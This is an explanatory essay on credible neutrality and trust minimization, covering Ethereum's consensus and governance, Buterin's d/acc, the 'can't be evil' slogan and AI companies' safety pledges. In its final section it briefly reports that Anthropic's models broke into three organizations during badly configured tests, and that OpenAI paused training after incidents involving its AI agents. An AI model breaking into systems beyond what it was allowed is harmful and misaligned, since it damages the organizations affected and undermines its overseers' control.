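# Credible neutrality and trust minimization: from blockchain design to defensive technology and AI governance

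## Intermediaries, blockchains and the problem the two ideals address

Credible neutrality and trust minimization are two ideals for designing rules and the systems that carry them out. A mechanism, such as an auction or a vote, is a set of rules and incentives that turns many people's inputs into a decision. It is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it does not favor or disfavor specific people. Trust minimization means designing a system to depend on the good behavior of as few people as possible, in as few ways as possible. Both ideals took shape among the developers of Ethereum, a public blockchain that went online in 2015. Its founder, the programmer and writer Vitalik Buterin, later made them part of defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a wider program for technology, which brought them into the debate over who should control AI.

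US sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague are a recent example of the problem both ideals address. On 6 February 2025, President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. After further rounds, nine staff members, including six judges, were under sanctions, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Khan's bank accounts were closed, and judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost the use of her credit cards. Another judge, Nicolas Guillou, noticed the effects mostly online and compared his situation to digital time travel into the past, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. Khan also lost his ICC email account. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied this, saying the company's actions did not involve "the cessation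 of services to the ICC", according to *Life under sanctions* on the site Justice Info.

Goodwill would not have been enough to make these companies' restraint reliable. US companies that serve a sanctioned person risk severe civil and criminal penalties, as Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) explains, so even a firm that sympathizes with its customer has strong reason to comply. Moving to a provider in another country helps only sometimes. Khan switched to a Swiss email service, but judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza says in *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* that her Dutch bank cancelled her card out of "over-compliance", because European banks fear for their relations with American ones.

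Banks and email providers are trusted intermediaries, parties that users cannot check or replace and so must rely on to act properly. Each sits at a chokepoint, where one or a few parties can block, alter or observe what everyone else does. The Ethereum community's answer is to build systems that nobody can control in this way, so that the operator "can't be evil" whatever its intentions. However, a payment system that cannot cut off a sanctioned judge also cannot cut off the autocrats and crime bosses whom governments normally sanction.

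### The parts of a blockchain

A bank has power over its customers because it keeps the ledger, the record of who owns what. Whoever keeps the only authoritative copy can freeze an entry. A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep in parallel. They add changes in batches called blocks, and each block refers to the one before it, which fixes the order of events.

The difficulty is getting the computers to agree. A simple vote would fail because one person can pose as many participants to gain extra weight (a Sybil attack). Voters therefore have to commit resources. Bitcoin requires them to use computing power. Ethereum did the same until September 2022 and has since used proof of stake, in which voters, called validators, lock up money that the system can destroy. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, in Ethereum's own documentation, a validator deposits 32 ether (ETH, the network's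 currency) and runs three programs that check new blocks, vote on them and occasionally propose one. Validators lose some or all of their deposit if they propose more than one block in the same turn or cast contradictory votes. A validator that offends alone loses around 1% of its stake, while one that offends together with a large share of the others can lose all of it.

Ethereum has two kinds of account, according to the developer notes *What is a Transaction*. Whoever holds the private key, a secret number, controls an ordinary account. The other kind, a smart contract, is controlled by code that is stored on the blockchain and runs as written when someone calls it. A smart contract can hold assets and act as an escrow agent or an exchange without an employee who might refuse a customer.

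Space on Ethereum is scarce because every validator repeats every computation. Much activity has therefore moved to layer 2 networks such as Arbitrum, Optimism and Base, which are separate networks that bundle transactions and settle them on Ethereum. These networks often reintroduce an operator. On Linea, another layer 2 network, a component called the sequencer orders transactions and builds the blocks, according to Linea's *Transaction lifecycle*. Bridges raise a similar issue. They let assets on one blockchain be used on another, usually by locking them on the first. Chainlink's *Cross-chain bridges and associated risks* distinguishes custodial bridges, whose users hand their assets to an operator and rely on its reputation, from bridges that store and release funds through smart contracts and add no new party to trust.

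All of this runs on client software, the programs that validators and other participants install. The code is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change it, and several independent teams maintain competing versions. According to *Ethereum core governance explained*, these versions are written in six programming languages, and no authority exists to settle the teams' disagreements. Anyone may write a proposal to change the protocol, as *Introduction to Ethereum governance* says. The overview *eth governance* notes that using the network requires nobody's permission, but changing its rules takes wide coordination.

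The social layer is the people who write and run the software and can agree to change it. They change it through a fork. Developers release a version with new rules that take effect at a block chosen in advance, and computers that do not update can no longer validate blocks under those rules, as Cyfrin's *ERCs vs EIPs* explains. If enough people refuse the change, the chain splits permanently. This happened in 2016, when most of the community rewrote the ledger to undo a theft from a contract called The DAO and a minority kept the original.

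*Decentralized crypto governance*, from the University of Basel, found that thousands of people take part in the social layer's public discussions, but that ten individuals had proposed 68% of the core changes Ethereum adopted. On average, ten people were responsible for 80% of the code changes to each client. This concentration has been falling slowly. Writing the changes gives these people less power than control would, since others must still choose to run the code, but it does let them decide which options are considered. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that first stewarded the project, denies in its published mandate that it owns or rules Ethereum. It wants the network to pass a "walkaway test": to keep working and evolving if the Foundation and today's core developers vanished. It also writes that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly", which concedes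 that a social layer can override them.

### One transaction, from wallet to final block

Suppose that someone whose bank card has stopped working wants to pay a friend in ether. The payment passes through several hands.

1. **The wallet** is the program that writes the payment order and signs it with the payer's private key. The signature covers the contents, so any later change to the amount or the recipient would make it invalid. Only a faulty or malicious wallet can alter the payment itself, by getting the payer to sign something other than what the screen shows.
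2. **A node**, a computer on the network, receives the order from the wallet. It checks that the signature fits and that the payer has enough ether, adds the order to a list of pending transactions and passes it on to other nodes. Its operator can see the order and can drop it, in which case the payer can turn to another node or run one at home.
3. **A builder** chooses pending transactions and arranges them into a block. Specialized firms assemble most blocks and hand them to validators through third-party go-betweens, according to Investing News Network's *Glamsterdam's Impact on Ethereum* (2026). They arrange transactions for profit. A builder can leave the payment out, and the go-between can decline to deliver the block. The order of transactions hardly matters for a plain payment, but for a trade it can change the price that the customer gets.
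4. **The proposer** is the validator whose turn it is to publish a block. Time runs in slots of 12 seconds, and the protocol draws one proposer at random for each. A proposer can ignore the payment, but only for its own slot. If nine proposers in ten refused it and the draws were independent, the payment would still wait only ten slots on average, or two minutes.
5. **The other validators** run the block's transactions again and reject the block if the results do not match. A randomly drawn committee then votes on it. Where two versions of the chain compete, the software follows the one with the greater weight of votes, so a group with more than half the stake could make its own version win and keep the payment out for as long as it held together.

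A block that has collected votes can still, in principle, be displaced until a second kind of vote makes it final. Every 32 slots (6.4 minutes) form an epoch, and the first block of each epoch serves as a checkpoint. Validators vote on pairs of checkpoints. Once validators with two thirds of all stake back a pair, the later checkpoint is justified, and the earlier one, already justified in the previous round, becomes final along with everything before it. A payment normally becomes final about 15 minutes after it is made.

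A final block is hard to undo because two conflicting checkpoints would each need votes from two thirds of the stake. Those shares add up to four thirds, so validators with at least one third of the stake must have voted for both. Their signatures prove the contradictory votes, and the protocol can destroy their deposits. Reversing a final payment would be a safety failure, in which something forbidden happens, and would cost validators at least a third of everything staked.

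A liveness failure, in which something permitted cannot be done for a time, is easier to cause. Validators with one third of the stake can keep the rest from reaching the two thirds needed to make blocks final. After four epochs without a final block, the protocol starts to drain the holdouts' deposits until the others make up two thirds again. The last defense the documentation describes against a hostile majority is the social layer, where honest validators can continue the minority chain and persuade exchanges and applications to follow them.

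Builders pose the main risk of exclusion for a payer, because a few firms do the building and proposers usually accept the blocks they deliver. Developers are preparing two remedies. An upgrade named Glamsterdam would write the handoff between builder and proposer into Ethereum's rules, which would make the go-betweens unnecessary, but builders would still choose which transactions to include. Inclusion lists, meant for the following upgrade, would make it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions. Neither was in force in late November 2026. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), Glamsterdam had no date for the main network, and some developers wanted to drop the inclusion lists to free resources for defenses against quantum computers.

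The payment may also depend on companies outside the chain. To convert the ether into euros, the friend will probably need an exchange, an ordinary firm subject to ordinary law. The Basel researchers also identify the issuers of stablecoins, tokens that track the value of a currency such as the dollar, as a possible point of concentrated control.

### Two ideals, four combinations

People in the Ethereum community often praise neutrality and trust minimization together. A system can have either without the other, because neutrality depends on whom the rules favor and trust minimization depends on what happens to the rules if somebody misbehaves.

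| | Needs little trust | Needs trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Ethereum's random draw of proposers, which takes no account of who the validators are | An honest referee, who applies the same rules to both teams |
| **Partial** | An unstoppable smart contract that pays its author 1% of every transfer | A list of sanctioned individuals, which works only if banks and email providers carry it out |

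The referee may have a spotless record, but the players cannot know whether the next match will be fair. Everyone can predict exactly what the contract will do, including whom it will enrich, but seeing the favoritism in its code doesn't make the contract any fairer. A neutral rule that depends on an operator stays neutral only as long as the operator doesn't interfere with it. An email provider's terms of service may treat all customers alike, but they do little to protect a customer whom a government has singled out by name.

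To be credibly neutral, a process must be fair in a way that outsiders can see. A lottery drawn behind a closed door may be fair, but it doesn't meet this requirement. Buterin has offered four design rules for meeting it. Trust minimization helps because anyone can confirm the neutrality of a process they can rerun and check. But it also removes the chance to correct mistakes as a referee could, so a contract that nobody can stop will repeat an error until its funds run out.

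Ethereum has relied to some extent on trust in one person, Buterin, even though the project aims to do without trusted people. Nathan Schneider, the media scholar who edited Buterin's *Proof of Stake* (2022), writes in his introduction that credible neutrality is a principle for designing systems and also describes the role Buterin has come to play as a leader. Schneider calls him a "benevolent dictator" who owes the position less to any office than to the trust he inspired.

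### Defensive accelerationism and the disputed questions

Buterin carried these ideas beyond blockchains in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as much as its speed. He calls his alternative d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. "Differential" means that some technologies should be sped up and others should not. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without giving central authorities more power. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he describes it as extending crypto's underlying values (decentralization, censorship resistance, and an open global economy and society) to other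 areas of technology. Both crypto and d/acc are meant to work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

Supporters of d/acc conclude that powerful AI should not be controlled through a few chokepoints, no matter who holds them. Their opponents in AI governance answer that some dangers call for an authority that can stop a developer and is accountable for its decisions. Critics in political philosophy raise a separate objection, that no rule is neutral because every rule reflects a choice about what counts as equal treatment. Much of the disagreement is about particular cases. Blockchains have already faced state pressure to exclude certain users, and thieves have emptied contracts and bridges whose makers called them trustless, the community's word for strongly trust-minimized systems. AI raises newer questions about whether a limit on computing hardware can bind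 everyone equally, whether AI models can help make collective decisions without biasing them, and whether a model's own values can be neutral. Another problem is capability asymmetry, a gap in skill, speed or resources that lets some participants gain far more than others from the same rules. Ethereum's rules treat a hobbyist and a professional trading firm alike, but the firm earns more from them. It is unclear whether equal rules would still protect anyone if some participants were AI systems far more capable than the rest.

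## Credible neutrality as a test for mechanisms

People often accept outcomes from a general rule that they would resent from a decision-maker. In his essay arguing for credible neutrality, Buterin (2020) observes that some people object when a government spends 5% of GDP on chosen industries but not when it enforces property rights, which moves far more wealth. Some object when a blockchain's developers give coins to recipients they picked, but not when the software pays billions of dollars to miners, whose computers secured both Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time. Buterin thinks these reactions are partly inconsistent but also reflect a real difference, since people can more easily agree that a rule treats everyone reasonably fairly than that a committee chose the right winners. He concludes that mechanisms which decide high-stakes outcomes should be credibly neutral.

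He explains the standard through paired examples. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" passes, but giving Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code does not. A social network passes if it hides any post flagged by five people, but fails if it hides whatever its moderators consider prejudiced. Outsiders can check whether a miner produced a block, but they have to trust someone else's judgment of Bob's merit or a post's prejudice, even if that judgment is right. Still, neutrality guarantees little, since any five people who coordinate could use the flag rule to hide any post they dislike.

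People join a payment network or a voting system only if they expect others to stay, so its neutrality has to be visible to more than insiders. A shopkeeper who has read Ethereum's rules and correctly finds them fair will still leave if she thinks her customers believe the network is rigged, because she expects them to leave and a currency that no customer uses is worthless to her. Her customers reason about her in the same way. To keep everyone in, the fairness of the rules has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone sees it and sees that everyone else sees it. Buterin therefore wants neutrality so plain that a relatively uneducated observer can recognize it, even in the face of hostile propaganda.

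Ethereum only partly meets this standard. A random draw among validators is easy to understand, but the documents that define the protocol are not. *Unveiling Ethereum's governance* (Koetter, 2024) summarizes the University of Basel study of who writes Ethereum's changes and reports that the proposals typically require college-level reading. Most users rely on experts to tell them that the rules are fair.

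### The four rules

Buterin gives designers four rules: don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, make the code open and its execution publicly verifiable, keep the mechanism simple, and don't change it too often.

The mechanism's rules leave out specific people and outcomes so that the result comes from what participants do. In a market, Charlie goes bankrupt because customers stop buying his widgets, not because someone decrees that David's are useful and his are not. Buterin applies the same reasoning to prejudice on social media. He hopes that prejudiced posts will not become prominent, but he wants users' downvotes to prevent it, because a diverse public will never agree on a list of forbidden opinions.

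The second rule requires more than open code, since an operator can publish fair rules and then break them. For example, in some sealed-bid auctions the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 70, the winner owes 70. But an auctioneer who alone sees the bids can claim that someone bid 99, and the winner cannot tell. Economists use "credible" in a narrower sense for this problem. As *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) recounts, Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to deviate in ways that no individual bidder could detect. They proved that no single-round, sealed-bid auction of one item can be credible, maximize revenue and make honest bidding the best strategy at the same time.

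Ferreira and Weinberg later achieved all three, under certain assumptions about how much bidders value the item, with an auction on a secure blockchain that nobody can censor. Chitra and colleagues then showed that any public broadcast channel would work. Everyone must be able to see the same record, and a blockchain is one way to provide it. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (Mamageishvili and Schlegel, 2020) extends the point to lotteries, where participants must otherwise trust the designer to draw fairly. None of this requires publishing what each participant did. Buterin recommends privacy so strong that voters could not prove how they voted even if they wanted to, which makes votes hard to buy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can confirm the count while the ballots stay secret.

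A simple mechanism leaves its designer little room to hide favors. Suppose a designer wants most of a reward to go to Bob without naming him. If the designer can set only the payment per accepted code change, raising it helps every developer in proportion to their accepted changes. Conditions, such as having joined before 2018 or writing in a certain programming language, give the designer more scope. Ten yes-or-no conditions can distinguish up to 1,024 groups, which could be enough to single out one developer in a thousand, even though each condition looks harmless. Buterin argues that fifty interacting parameters would probably let a designer reach any desired outcome, whereas one or two would not. He concedes that even a simple rule can favor a broad group such as the rich. Ethereum's 32-ether deposit is a single number, but it prevents anyone with less from running a validator alone.

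The rule against frequent change makes it harder for designers to favor particular people. A designer can write a rule to favor her friends only if she can foresee what position they will be in when it applies. Buterin calls the inability to foresee this a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. In Buterin's version, the ignorance comes from the passage of time. Whoever wrote Ethereum's rules in 2015 could hardly predict who would profit from them ten years later. A revision "resets the clock", because the people making it know who holds what today.

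Ethereum's largest change, the move to proof of stake in 2022, was a hard case for this rule because it took the block reward away from owners of mining hardware and gave it to owners of ether. In its defense, developers had planned the move long before. According to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Foundation Is "Not the Center of Ethereum," Claims Vitalik Buterin*, the Foundation's original task was to complete a series of development phases, the last of which ended in 2022. Announcing a change years ahead keeps part of the veil in place, since the authors cannot know who will own ether by then, but it protects less against authors who already own a lot of ether.

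### Two ways to pay developers

Ethereum depends on open-source software that its developers give away, so somebody has to pay them. The Ethereum Foundation chooses which teams to support. It writes in its mandate that it looks past short-term output to judge "patterns of choices and revealed preferences", and gives priority to teams that share its principles. A hypothetical fund might instead divide 100 ETH every three months among open-source projects, in proportion to the number of people who have given each project at least a small minimum amount.

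| Rule | The Foundation picks teams | The fund counts donors |
|---|---|---|
| No specific people or outcomes | Fails: staff choose the recipients | Passes: donors decide the split |
| Open and verifiable | Passes in part: the criteria and payments are public, but nobody can rerun a judgment | Passes if the donations and the code are on a blockchain |
| Simple | Fails: a judgment can take anything into account | Passes in part: three numbers to set, plus a test of who counts as a person |
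| Rarely changed | Unclear: the text is meant to last, but staff interpret it anew for applicants they know | Passes if the sponsors resist adjusting the numbers after each round |

The fund does better on all four rules, yet it could easily be the worse way to pay developers. Suppose three projects have 60, 30 and 10 donors and so receive 60, 30 and 10 ETH. The team behind the smallest project then opens 100 extra accounts and sends itself a tiny donation from each. The project now appears to have 110 of the 200 donors, so it collects 55 ETH, while the honest projects fall to 30 and 15. The attack costs almost nothing because the team gets its own donations back.

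To stop this Sybil attack, the fund needs someone to decide which accounts belong to separate people, which brings back some of the judgment the rule was supposed to replace. Quadratic funding, which is on Buterin's list of promising mechanisms and whose payouts also depend on how much each donor gives, has the same weakness. Buterin similarly argues that people distrust payments to developers more than payments to miners because it is harder to verify who is a developer than who is a miner.

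Even if every donor were honest, a fund that counts donors could underfund important work. The Foundation says it concentrates on critical work that nobody else will reliably do, such as long-term research and shared tests for Ethereum's competing client programs. Few users have heard of those tests, so such a fund would probably pay little for them. A committee can recognize that the tests matter, but outsiders then have to trust the committee.

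### When a less neutral mechanism is better

Buterin accepts that neutrality is never total. Block rewards favor people with access to hardware and cheap electricity, and capitalism favors the wealthy. He treats neutrality as a matter of degree and holds that some mechanisms are much more neutral than others. (Critics in political philosophy deny that there is a neutral standard for measuring those degrees.) He adds a second principle, efficacy, which requires a mechanism to solve the problem it exists for. A mechanism can be credibly neutral and still terrible, as many people say of patents.

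Buterin therefore rejects what he calls neutrality maximalism, the view that nothing should be done unless it can be done with complete neutrality. In early 2020, Bitcoin paid every miner 12.5 BTC per block and Ethereum paid 2 ETH, while neither protocol paid its developers anything. Both protocols treated all miners alike and all developers alike. However, the rewards implied that the last 20% of miners contributed more than all the developers together, which Buterin thinks unlikely. A community that accepts only very neutral mechanisms will solve only the problems that suit such mechanisms. People with other needs get no systematic support, which he considers a failure of neutrality in the broad sense.

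The argument is sound but easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to send money to friends can claim that no neutral mechanism exists yet. Buterin proposes limiting the damage in advance. A blockchain can pay developers from transaction fees rather than newly created coins, which sets a visible limit. It can phase out the payments unless people explicitly renew them. Or it can put the mechanism on a layer 2 network, which users can abandon if it goes wrong.

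The Foundation has since become stricter about temporary compromises. In its mandate, it warns against building in a chokepoint and promising to remove it when things are "more mature". Its example is a private network of trusted partners that would pass on transactions and "be decentralized later". The Foundation prefers to back a design that is open from the start, even if it takes longer to build.

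The two positions are closer than they look. A promise to decentralize later depends on someone giving up power, while an expiring payment ends unless someone renews it. But the payment's recipients have the money and the motive to campaign for renewal. Leaving a layer 2 network is also hard. Its users stay partly because the other users are there, and Buterin says abandoning it would take a coordinated effort.

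### Neutral protocols and partial people

In a February 2026 post on X, summarized in CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Is Neutral, People Aren't*, Buterin wrote that neutrality is for protocols such as Bitcoin, Ethereum and HTTP (the protocol that delivers web pages) and, within a limited scope, for certain institutions. Individuals should state their principles and criticize what conflicts with them. He was responding to controversy over his calling some applications "corposlop", meaning trend-following products that serve corporate goals at the expense of users. He compared his position to free speech, which, as Crypto News Navigator quotes him, leaves him "free to criticize you" but gives him no right to shut anyone down.

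Buterin's first reason was that "pretend neutrality", in which a person claims to be equally open to every view, hides the principles that person holds. His second was that a neutral protocol does not produce good applications by itself. In a passage that Binance reproduced, he points to Linux, a free operating system meant to empower its users that also underlies much of the software he dislikes. He argues that anyone who cares about that freedom has to build more than the system's core.

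This fits the four rules, which constrain mechanisms but not what participants want. An auction can be neutral even though every bidder wants to win. But Buterin and the Foundation are not quite like bidders, because they also help to write Ethereum's rules. An opinion piece on CoinDesk (2022) had already argued that Ethereum's founders should stop judging what others did with the platform. That demand makes more sense if developers and investors act on Buterin's opinions than if he is one voice among thousands.

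Some people who know the project well believe that they do. In a letter reported in The Block's *Former Ethereum Foundation developer questions Buterin's influence, sparking debate* (2025), Péter Szilágyi, the former lead developer of Geth, an Ethereum client program, claimed that five to ten people and one to three venture capital firms controlled most Ethereum projects. He wrote that the network's direction "always boiled down to your relationship with Vitalik". In *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, one anonymous respondent says Buterin unofficially has the final say on the software's direction. These are two people's impressions, and Szilágyi was also complaining about his pay, so they are weak evidence of how decisions are made.

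The Basel study gives firmer but mixed evidence. By early 2024 the Foundation had ties to more than 40% of proposals to change the core protocol, a share that had grown since 2019. Koetter reports that these proposals were no more likely to succeed than others, but *Decentralized crypto governance* reports that success correlated with the proposer's social outreach, community engagement and company affiliation. That may only mean that well-connected people write better proposals. But if the proposer's identity affects the result, the process for changing Ethereum falls short of the first rule, even though the protocol itself follows it.

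Buterin and the Foundation reply that they cannot impose anything. Buterin notes that the Foundation holds only about 0.16% of all ether, while some rival foundations reportedly control between 10% and 50% of their networks' tokens. The Foundation therefore could not outvote other validators, but its small share is weak evidence about its influence over the rules, because people can join discussions about the rules without owning ether. The Foundation's better argument is that it cannot force anyone to run new software. When the board of the Ethereum Foundation (2026) announced the mandate, it added that the document "imposes no obligation on anyone else".

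For applications, the evidence supports this reply. *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two technical standards for communication between AI agents. ERC-8004 is going through Ethereum's open process, while A2A began at Google and now has a steering committee of eight company representatives. A few people dominated both discussions to a similar degree, though the comparison is rough because only 142 of the 4,323 contributions concerned ERC-8004. The two differed in who could stop the work. The contracts for ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum in January 2026, while the standard was still a draft. Deploying them required nobody's approval, so the people who dominated the discussion could not veto it.

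Core changes offer no such freedom, because everyone on the network shares one set of core rules. The people who prepare those changes are also less independent of the Foundation than its announcement suggests. *Ethereum Foundation sued for firing employee who opposed 'suicide pledge'* (Tomlin, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a former manager, Kayleen Fulton, alleges that the Foundation told employees to commit to the mandate or be treated as having resigned. She says that 53 members of its protocol group declined to affirm the document "under coercion", and that the Foundation dismissed her after she organized opposition to part of the text and disclosed a cancer diagnosis. These are one side's claims, and the Foundation did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If they are accurate, the Foundation required people who work on a neutral protocol to endorse the Foundation's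 own principles.

The Foundation calls itself a "credibly neutral steward" in the same mandate, and Buterin said in May 2026 that it would become smaller and "more opinionated". Both descriptions can be true if the Foundation is neutral between companies and users but partial about principles. Its stated policy of certifying no projects and backing no particular brands fits this reading. Its choice of teams fits less well, because handing out money according to principles favors the people who share them.

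Buterin's distinction between neutral protocols and partial people therefore holds for the rules already in force. Validators' software checks whether a transaction is valid, regardless of his opinion of the application behind it. The distinction is weaker for future rules. He expects his influence within the Foundation to keep shrinking, but in *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again* (2023) he also wanted a strong social layer that "vigorously enforces its values" where incentives cannot. If he calls an application corposlop, its developer can still keep running it without his permission. But if a later upgrade put the application at a disadvantage, refusing to install the upgrade would help the developer only if enough other people also refused.

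## Trust minimization: replacing promises with enforcement

Trust minimization replaces a powerful party's promise to behave well with a design that makes misbehavior impossible, or at least expensive. For example, a developer whose application Buterin dislikes has little to fear from his disapproval if the software leaves Buterin no decisions to make. Its slogan, "can't be evil", is a response to Google's older "don't be evil".

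### From "don't be evil" to "can't be evil"

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set out the principle "Don't be evil" in their *Founders' IPO Letter* to investors. They described Google's search results as unbiased and said the company took no payment for including a site. The letter also said that each new share would carry one vote, while shares held by many existing owners would carry ten. The founders and their chief executive would control 37.6% of the votes, and all executives and directors together 61.4%. The founders intended this to protect the company's principles from impatient investors, but it also left outsiders unable to hold them to those principles. In February 2025, Google dropped its vows not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

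Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who devised smart contracts, had already argued in *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) that relying on such parties is a technical flaw, because a designer who assumes a trusted third party leaves someone else to make that party trustworthy, usually at greater cost. His main example was the certificate authority, a company that vouches for a website's identity. The designers of web encryption assumed that such companies would exist. Verisign, the most popular, could charge several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software itself cost users a few dollars. The authorities also decided who could run a secure site, since every such site needed a certificate.

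Szabo recommended replacing the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", so that "customers trust the exchange" becomes "customers are vulnerable to the exchange". He credited the suggestion to Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others. He did not think designers could remove every such vulnerability. More often, they replace a complicated institution with simpler ones plus some mathematics. Sometimes he preferred leaving a small security hole open to paying someone to guard it. For example, SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, does not rely on an authority to confirm a machine's identity when a user first connects. An impostor could exploit this, but Szabo knew of no case where one had breached a user's privacy that way, and SSH cost its users far less than certificates did.

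The phrase "can't be evil" came from Bitcoin developers. Austin Hill, a co-founder of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, recalled in its funding announcement that he and the cryptographer Adam Back wrote it on a whiteboard at the start of 2014. They wanted systems whose users would not have to rely on anyone's goodwill. Muneeb Ali, co-founder of the start-up Blockstack, made the phrase popular. In his late 2016 TEDx talk, *Welcome to the New Internet*, he contrasted it with Google's motto, "Don't be evil", and argued that no company should have enough power to choose whether to be evil.

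Ali's *Can't Be Evil* (2017) added the case of Cloudflare, a company that serves and protects websites. After years of staying neutral about content, it terminated the account of a neo-Nazi site. Ali objected that a single company could make this decision, though he did not dispute the decision itself. He also cited DreamHost, a web host that was fighting a US Justice Department demand for the IP addresses of visitors to an anti-Trump site. A host that holds such records may have to surrender them, even if it wants to protect its visitors. Ali would leave filtering to users, who can run their own block lists. Block lists spare people from pages they don't want to see, but they don't help someone whom a page threatens or defames.

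In *Can't Be Evil Is Bad Positioning*, the developer Hunter calls the slogan "can't be evil" provably false, because using a blockchain does not stop people or their applications from doing harm. He is right about applications, because anyone can write a smart contract that cheats its users. The slogan is easier to defend as a claim about operators, because once a contract's rules are in force, the people who run the network cannot quietly make an exception for one customer.

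Buterin and colleagues at the Ethereum Foundation restated the idea in November 2025 in the Trustless Manifesto. Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles* describes its main worry: as Ethereum grows, its users hand more and more to a shrinking circle of intermediaries. These include the gateways through which wallets reach the network, the sequencers of layer 2 networks, and even services meant to let people hold their own assets. The manifesto sets three laws:

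1. No critical secrets. No step of a protocol may depend on private information that one party holds, except the user's own.
2. No indispensable intermediaries. If a party that passes on or processes transactions stops doing so, any other participant who follows the rules must be able to take its place.
3. No unverifiable outcomes. Anyone must be able to check every result from public data.

An auctioneer who alone sees the bids breaks the first and third laws. A layer 2 network with a single sequencer breaks the second, unless its users have another way to get their transactions through. The manifesto uses email as a warning. Anyone can run a mail server because the protocol is open, but the big providers' filters treat mail from small servers as suspect, so nearly everyone relies on a few companies. The second law therefore requires that replacing an intermediary be practical as well as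 permitted. The manifesto is itself only a promise, since a developer who endorses it can still release a product with a single sequencer.

### Who can undo a restraint

There are four ways to restrain a powerful party: promises, law, incentives, and architecture. Law deters misbehavior with the threat of later punishment, incentives leave the party worse off if it misbehaves, and architecture makes it unable to misbehave. The four differ in who can undo them and how hard that is.

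| Restraint | Example | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Google's vow on weapons | The party that made it | Criticism, and perhaps some staff and customers |
| Law | Rules that oblige a bank to honor a contract | Legislators, courts, or a government that stops enforcing it | A political or legal fight |
| Incentive | The deposits of Ethereum's validators | Anyone willing to pay the penalty | The deposit |
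| Architecture | The signature check on a payment | Enough people to install different software, or someone who finds a flaw in it | Persuading those people, or finding the flaw |

Ethereum relies on both architecture and incentives, and the slogan obscures the difference. Validators cannot spend someone else's ether, but they can cast contradictory votes if they are willing to lose their deposits. An attacker with enough money, or with enough to gain elsewhere, may accept that loss.

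Architecture can also change. Reversing the theft from The DAO required thousands of people to act together in public, though no one had to break any cryptography. Google, by contrast, could rewrite its principles in a day. Architecture therefore protects users well against a single operator but less well against a large majority that agrees on a change.

Unlike the others, law has courts that can deal with conduct nobody foresaw. In an earlier essay, *Smart Contracts*, Szabo called this reactive security. After a breach, judges decide what physical steps, such as arrest or confiscation, an enforcement agency should take. He thought good contract design could reduce the need for it but not eliminate it. But whoever controls the law can turn it against people it used to protect, as the United States did with the judges in The Hague.

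### Two promises by AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which may leave the world no safer. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

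The reasoning is plausible, since one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals from building their models. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone who relied on the pledge was relying on how Anthropic would later judge the competition. The company could change the text without any outsider's consent, and the main consequence was criticism.

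Anthropic did later pause some work without the pledge. In a post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI also suspended some training in August and again in September after incidents involving its own AI agents. These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes pause work when the danger is visible and involves their own systems, but each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

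In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. The other two depend on rivals and governments, which fits the reason Anthropic had given for dropping its pledge.

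On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A voluntary text may have been the only one that all the signatories would accept. Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

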